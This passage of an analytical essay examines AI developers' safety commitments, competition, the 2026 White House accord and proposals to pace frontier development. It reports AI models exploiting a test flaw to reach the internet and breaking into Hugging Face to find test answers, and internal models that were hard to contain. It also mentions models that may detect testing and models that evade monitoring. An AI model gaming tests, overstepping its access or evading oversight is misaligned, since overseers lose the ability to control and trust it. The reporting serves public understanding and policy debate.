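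Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and added in the July version that it would "strongly consider" doing so. But any company has that freedom. The 2023 promise was valuable because it removed that freedom, at least until the board changed the policy.

The new reporting rules are stricter in some respects. Anthropic must report on internal models that pose significant extra risks, and it must say when it considers a risk high, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Outside reviewers can see an almost complete report and publish their disagreements. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report came from a review of this kind.

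### Competition, uncertainty and politics

Anthropic says competition was a reason for the change. It argues that total risk depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation to Business Insider.

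However, Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. It wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A lone pause also might not make the world less safe. In Gan's model, one lab that slows down alone still achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction of a common limit. Anthropic's argument holds only if its safety research and influence would reduce risk by more than this.

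Anthropic (2026) gives two other main reasons in its announcement of the change. One is that tests rarely show clearly whether a model has become dangerous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models also become available before such studies finish. A company that paused on evidence like this would have trouble persuading governments or rivals to join it.

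The other reason is political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, but American policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards may also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which says that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

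These explanations are plausible but don't account for the form of the new policy. If ambiguous tests had been the only problem, Anthropic could have kept the pause and let outside experts decide when it applied. Instead, it made its remaining promises to delay depend on what its rivals do. Competition also makes uncertainty a bigger problem, since a company without rivals could wait for the laboratory trial to finish. Even a monopolist would lose sales during a pause, though, so rivalry can't explain all of the reluctance.

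Even without competitors, a strict pause rule can put pressure on the people who test a model to call it safe, because calling it dangerous would stop most of the company's work. Removing the automatic pause could make their reports more honest, but it would also remove the main consequence of a bad result.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by labs worthless. Anthropic followed its own procedure for amending the policy, so it did not break the letter of it. But a company that can withdraw a promise shortly before it becomes expensive gives the public little protection from competitive pressure.

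### OpenAI's promises about its rivals

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

If OpenAI stopped competing with a rival that was close to building AGI and helped it instead, the race would become a joint project at its most dangerous stage, although fewer independent developers would remain. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to success. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Given the projections for Claude's share of Anthropic's research, Anthropic could now plausibly meet the condition that a rival be likely to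 succeed within two years. OpenAI could still argue that AI research is only one kind of work, or that Anthropic isn't safe enough to deserve its help.

The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, does not repeat the promise. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects that the company will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could cover more situations than the charter's clause, but OpenAI does not commit to stop competing in any of them.

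OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to adjust its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

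Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. If the rival's model already lets criminals do most of what OpenAI's would, these conditions would let OpenAI drop to 4, since it could argue that it had barely increased the overall risk. A third developer with the same rule could do likewise, so developers with this rule could all end up just above the careless rival. The requirement to announce the change would at least let governments and customers object.

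Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when OpenAI published it. They also objected that the framework no longer required OpenAI to test whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning.

Anthropic rejected this kind of reasoning in 2023 but accepted a version of it in 2026. By then, both companies had written into their policies that a rival's carelessness could affect what they considered acceptable.

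### The Pentagon's demands

Early in 2026 Anthropic kept a promise under heavy government pressure. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) then demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it feared the military could use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

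The department threatened to end its contracts with Anthropic and label the company a "supply chain risk". Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* reports that officials also considered using the Defense Production Act, a law that could force the company to comply. On 27 February the Pentagon announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to stop working with Anthropic. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* recounts that OpenAI announced its own agreement shortly afterwards.

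OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents the deal as stricter than Anthropic's earlier contract. OpenAI lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Its models would run only in the cloud, so the military could not install them on a drone. OpenAI would keep control of its safety filters, and its employees with security clearance would monitor how the models were used.

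The contract language OpenAI published prohibits less than its red lines do. The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, but the restriction does not apply where none of them requires it. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so the government could not loosen the contract by changing the rules later.

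On 2 March OpenAI announced additional terms that forbid intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use the service. Transformer called OpenAI's original claims about surveillance misleading at best. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof that the limits would hold. Outsiders can't see how the military uses the models, so they can't check whether it stays within those limits.

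The pressure in this case came from a customer, but competition made it stronger because a government that can turn to another supplier loses less by banning the first. However, OpenAI claimed the same limits as Anthropic plus one more, asked the department to offer every lab the same terms, and told the government that Anthropic should not receive the designation. The rivalry may therefore have led to similar stated limits backed by weaker wording.

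Anthropic lost military work, but its revenue kept growing quickly. In March, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, so most customers were unaffected.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. A federal judge in California found in the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban on 25 September, in a separate case about a different rule. The vote was 2–1, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but accepted that the department could reasonably fear the company would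 build restrictions into Claude that blocked authorised military work. A developer's safety limits can therefore be a legal reason for the military to exclude it.

Anthropic lost one large customer by refusing particular uses, but a long pause in training could make it fall behind the frontier and lose most of its customers as a result. This may explain why, within the same week, the company kept its promise to refuse those uses and withdrew its promise to pause.

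### Testing time, safety spending and ratings

Written policies show what companies are willing to promise, but outsiders have few measurements of what those companies do. The Decoder mentioned reports in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. This is consistent with developers racing each other, but shorter reviews are not necessarily worse. OpenAI said at the time that it was releasing improvements more often and had built automated tests to keep up. Automated tests can do in a day what would take people weeks, but they can't speed up a laboratory trial with human volunteers.

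In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter deadline had forced its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also admitted that its latest evaluations had been three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full abilities. These lapses were small, and the public knows about them only because Anthropic disclosed them.

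Safety spending is even harder to track. In one week in July 2026, Anthropic used 6 percent of its research compute for safety work, close to the 5 percent that Gan assumes for competing labs. That week may not be typical, and the figure depends on what the company counts as safety. Compute is also a poor measure of safety work that needs many people and few chips. Above all, a single figure can't show a trend, so outsiders would need the same figure from several companies over several years to learn whether competition reduces safety spending.

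Outside ratings are low but don't show a clear decline. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C− in its *AI Safety Index*. No company scored higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The index depends partly on what companies publish, so a careful developer that disclosed little would score badly. The grades came before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

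### Models that developers held back

The best evidence against a simple race to the bottom is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. According to Amodei, the wait used up much of the company's lead.

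The danger was at least partly real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. That lead also made it easier for Anthropic to wait, as Askell and colleagues would expect, and Anthropic's policy commits the company to the most caution when it is ahead. The Mythos restriction therefore shows that a leader can hold back, but not that a developer in a close race would.

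Safety commitments may now be facing a larger test. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

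A developer that keeps a model from customers loses revenue, but it can still compete if its own researchers can use the model. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its 2023 policy separated the risks of selling a dangerous model from the risks of having one, which could cause harm if someone stole it or if it escaped during internal use. Anthropic had therefore promised to have protections in place before training such a model, as well as before selling it. The models held back in late 2026 are much weaker evidence of restraint about development than of restraint about sales.

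### The "race to the top"

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also raise standards. If customers, employees or governments approve of a safeguard one company has adopted, its rivals have a reason to copy it. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", and in February 2026 it assessed how well the idea had worked.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy had some success in influencing other developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies also introduced filters like Anthropic's that block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes such frameworks as a foundation for these laws.

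OpenAI and Google may have been responding to the same people and political pressure as Anthropic, so the timing doesn't prove that they copied it. Anthropic had taken the idea from the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, and the British government was already promoting such policies in 2023. Still, a working example probably made the idea easier to adopt, and Anthropic showed that a company could use filters and keep growing.

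The measures that spread furthest demanded fairly little of developers and were easy for outsiders to see. Publishing a framework takes little effort, and a filter affects only a small share of requests. A promise to stop training is a much greater burden, and Anthropic withdrew the best-known one, which it had made itself. Under its current policy, if a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

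Companies can also copy each other's weaker rules. OpenAI added a clause on careless rivals ten months before Anthropic began considering the risks posed by competitors in its own decisions. Anthropic may have reached this position independently, but the similarity is as good an argument for a race to the bottom as the spread of safety frameworks is for a race to the top.

Laws can protect a standard that companies have already adopted by requiring all of them to keep it, so that none can gain an advantage by dropping it. But the laws that Anthropic cites mainly require developers to publish and assess their plans for handling dangerous models, and don't force any developer to stop training one.

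### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, organised a public statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, in The Next Web, reports that the organisers also cite Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

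The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark. Some were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement also singles out a company whose failures are easier to document than those of more secretive rivals, because it has published some of the most detailed safety commitments.

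The accusation that Anthropic is racing is still hard to dismiss, since METR found that the company's research had sped up greatly in the year it dropped the promise. Anthropic's main defence is still the one it gave in February, that a careful developer can do more good by staying at the frontier than by leaving it to careless ones. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop first.

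## The 2026 proposals to slow development together

If all the leading developers slowed down at once, none would have to do so before its rivals. Supporters call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of model capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The idea went from a staff petition to a White House signing ceremony in two months. By December 2026, companies had let in outside evaluators and published figures they had closely guarded, but they had not announced a shared limit on how fast capabilities would grow.

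### From a staff petition to the White House

An accident at OpenAI made the subject urgent. The company was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, when the models exploited a flaw in the test system to reach the internet. They then broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face, which they inferred might hold the answers to the test. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were extremely focused on solving the test.

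On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their statement says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down, but does not ask for a pause. The signers included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

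The signatories agreed on little beyond the text. The Decoder quotes a Google employee who signed despite thinking that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, because a planned slowdown would still be better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved. OpenAI responded cautiously, saying that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

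Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in showed a group of AI agents attacking targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

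1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

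The first step makes the second more practical, because evaluators inside a company could see a model months before customers do. Their early access would reduce the secrecy that makes restraint hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside some banks.

He says he did not support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He thinks an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists his plans for that time, including better testing and more research on how models work inside.

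Amodei's main competitors quickly backed him. Alberto reports in the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Supporting the rest of the plan committed them to very little because nobody had proposed a specific limit.

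President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. Alberto concluded that the slowdown probably wouldn't happen.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary agreement on controls and audits, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The other signers were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

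Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
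- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The first layer would cover the Hugging Face break-in, and the third gives outsiders a role that most companies had not promised them before. But the accord has no penalties and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, no common method of testing. Each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to that company's board, so rivals might never learn that the company had failed its audit. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the signers accepted that governments might later turn it into law.

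The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. A company could pass every audit while doubling its pace, and in Gan's model, audits of this kind do not change the reward for speed. The accord therefore supports the first of Amodei's steps but not the part of the second that would slow development. The signers do commit to meet regularly and update their safety standards, and they could discuss a limit at those meetings.

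### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone furthest on evaluators. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access its internal risk teams have. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, reports that the work has begun.

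Evaluators have had less access than promised. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the companies for letting evaluators in but says they have not provided full employee-like access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic cut parts of METR's report out of the same concern, but the cuts matter less for a pacing agreement than for public debate, because rivals would not need to see the evidence themselves if an evaluator they trusted could tell them whether a company had crossed an agreed line.

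Anthropic has also slowed its own development slightly. It postponed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work (alignment means making models behave as their developers intend). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

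To estimate roughly how much these waits could slow a developer, suppose it needs 120 days to get from one frontier model to the next and its research stops completely during the wait. A 14-day wait would then slow it by about 10 percent, a 60-day wait by 33 percent and a 90-day wait by 43 percent. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model. But the effect would grow if new models became much better at research than old ones, which is when a limit would be most useful.

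Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check the new one, and that the models bringing in money came out as planned. Still, Tech Trenches believes the company did postpone something, because Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is harder to check because it exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

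Governments have made a little progress on cooperation. In a footnote to his second essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. The two governments would be unlikely to agree on limits to AI development if they couldn't discuss accidents, though a hotline alone wouldn't slow development.

### What antitrust law allows

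Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A company that breaks it can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years.

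As with pricing, how the law treats a delay depends on whether the companies agreed to it. OpenAI could see Anthropic postpone a training run and decide on its own to do the same, but if the two companies first promised each other to wait, a court could examine the promise.

Courts automatically condemn some such agreements, including those between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

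An agreement on release dates would be at serious risk of failing either test. It would keep a better product from customers, and the companies would no longer have to worry about a rival launching first. In a similar case in 1969, the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing on when to install them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

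A safety motive might not protect an agreement to slow development from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is beneficial, and exceptions are left to Congress. Developers would be making a very similar argument if they claimed that competition makes AI dangerous.

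Shared safety tests are much easier to defend legally than an agreement to slow development. Suppose three developers agree on how to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Each can still release any model at any time, and customers can compare the results. The legal risk rises if the developers also promise not to release a model that fails, or if they share their launch plans while designing the test.

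In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies said they would normally not challenge a collaboration whose members had no more than 20 percent of the market. The three largest developers, which had 88 percent of business spending on models in 2025, would not have qualified, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would assess larger collaborations. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into what new guidance should contain.

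New guidelines would help with tests but probably not with a speed limit, because they only describe how the agencies intend to act. Customers and state governments can still sue the developers, and customers who win can collect three times what an illegal delay cost them. This is why Amodei sought a waiver from antitrust law.

The government can already grant something similar under the Defense Production Act, which officials considered using against Anthropic in February. The Act also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. But the government would have to support the agreement, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

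### The cartel objection

Hanley and Rao, writing from the left, and *The American Conservative*, from the right, both object that coordinated pacing would create a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to compete less. People who agree on little else can share this objection because it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is.

Developers would gain a great deal from slowing down together. Suppose the best model earns its developer $1 billion a month until a rival releases a better one, usually after four months. If the rivals agree to wait three months longer, the model earns another $3 billion, even if nobody does any safety work in that time. Developers could also spend less on research, since none would fear falling behind. For months, outsiders might be unable to tell whether an agreement was making AI safer or only making its developers richer.

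Smaller developers have a different complaint. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that the large companies met officials at the White House in August to settle how the government would handle frontier models, and that smaller labs were unhappy with a rulebook they couldn't see. The accord could add to this problem because its six corporate signers will write the industry's standards at their own meetings, and those standards may become law for everyone.

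Even fair rules can favour large firms. If a permanent team of evaluators cost $10 million a year, Anthropic could pay for it with less than two hours' revenue at its third-quarter pace. A developer earning $50 million a year would have to spend a fifth of its revenue.

Some of what Anthropic has asked for doesn't fit the cartel theory. According to Zvi, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause even if they have followed the rules. Companies that use regulation to protect themselves usually ask for the opposite. Anthropic also wants lawmakers to lower the training compute threshold for rules on large developers from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect the company more than most others because it trains its models efficiently.

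But Anthropic's motives matter less than what an agreement would let companies do, since a waiver would protect every company in the agreement, including any that joined for the money. One proposal is therefore a narrow safe harbour, a law that protects only listed activities. It could cover sharing safety tests, incident reports and security methods, while leaving prices, customers and release dates under ordinary antitrust law. Congress took this approach in 2015, when it exempted companies that shared information about cyberattacks.

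A safe harbour this narrow would answer most of the cartel objection, but it would not allow companies to agree on a speed limit. The government could set the limit instead. Companies don't have to agree with each other to obey a law, so the Sherman Act would not stand in the way. They can also lobby for the law together, because courts protect joint petitions to the government. The July statement and Amodei's call for legislation are therefore on much safer legal ground than a private pact would be.

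Government rules can still serve the companies that helped write them. Zvi suspects that a determined developer could comply on paper with any requirement for risk reports. He adds that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another for its own decisions. A limit that ended only when outside experts confirmed a safety milestone would be less useful to a cartel than one the companies could extend themselves.

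### Pachocki's proposed ceiling

A speed limit needs a speedometer. The most detailed proposal is by Pachocki, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November. He suggests limiting how well a model can predict text after pre-training. The usual measure is the loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0. Perplexity (e^L) expresses the same loss on a different scale.

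OpenAI measures this on its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving major mathematical problems about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 percent. Pachocki argues that each of these seemingly small gains brought abilities that nobody had predicted. He expects more such abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about 50 percent.

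He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They would then set the next limit. He thinks AI could produce a burst of discoveries about pre-training as early as 2027, and that safety research probably won't keep up.

Loss has some advantages as a measure. Researchers have tracked it since the earliest language models, whereas most capability tests become useless once models solve nearly all of the problems. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on compute misses. A METR employee quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers it to compute for this reason. McCandlish warns that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone would miss some strong models, and says that relying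 on that threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

Pachocki acknowledges that developers train on different data and test on different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. He also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3.

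### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures, along with a larger objection. The loss measures only pre-training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, and this can make it far more capable without changing the loss. IT之家 reports his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

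| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A limit on loss alone could also push developers towards riskier methods. If they could not improve pre-training, they would rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise a score instead of doing what its developer wants. The Hugging Face break-in, in which models hacked a website to find test answers, is an extreme example. Kaplan also points out that Anthropic's larger recent models did better on automated tests of misbehaviour, with misalignment scores ranging from 3.19 for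 the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But he cautions that larger models may be better at noticing when they are being tested.

The two scientists disagree less than these examples suggest. Pachocki had conceded that reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering the loss, and he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and objects mainly to using it alone. The examples also come from a period when OpenAI made most of its progress after pre-training. Zvi notes that its pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved sharply since, so loss may be a better guide to the next models than it was to the ones in the table.

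Kaplan prefers to combine capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors inside the company. He also supports a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. These measures cover more of the danger, but capability tests come late. A developer can measure loss during pre-training and stop, but by the time it tests a finished model, the model already exists and someone could steal it. Developers could also make a model look weaker than it is by testing it carelessly.

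Anthropic has begun publishing three other figures: how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Gan's common rule would limit the share of compute used to make models more capable, and the third figure is the closest to that. It would also be easy to dispute, because the same experiment can improve both safety and capability.

For a first limit, developers would need a measure that is hard to cheat and roughly tracks the danger, but it would not have to measure intelligence exactly. No single number proposed so far meets both requirements, so a workable limit would probably need several, with evaluators who can see how a company produced them. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all, which is too pessimistic for a first limit.

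### China and a legal ban

The most common objection to any American limit is that China would not observe it. Amodei partly agrees. In a passage Qian quotes, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. If American developers slowed to three-quarters of their current pace and Chinese developers did not slow, a six-month lead would last two years.

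Chinese developers would probably slow down, however, because they learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk considers two kinds of limit. Restricting American developers' compute or their use of AI in research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer might not shrink the lead at all, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy. But research inside the companies would continue as fast as before, so holding models back wouldn't reduce the dangers of unreleased models.

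Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make a slowdown acceptable, and none had a clear answer. Without a number, the United States could postpone a slowdown indefinitely, however far behind China was.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than pacing. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objects that the list of traits is broad enough to criminalise AI that people already use.

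The bill would avoid the antitrust problem because it wouldn't rely on an agreement between companies. But it has not become law, and Amodei considers stopping development both infeasible and undesirable. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. The legislation Amodei proposed that month also included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.
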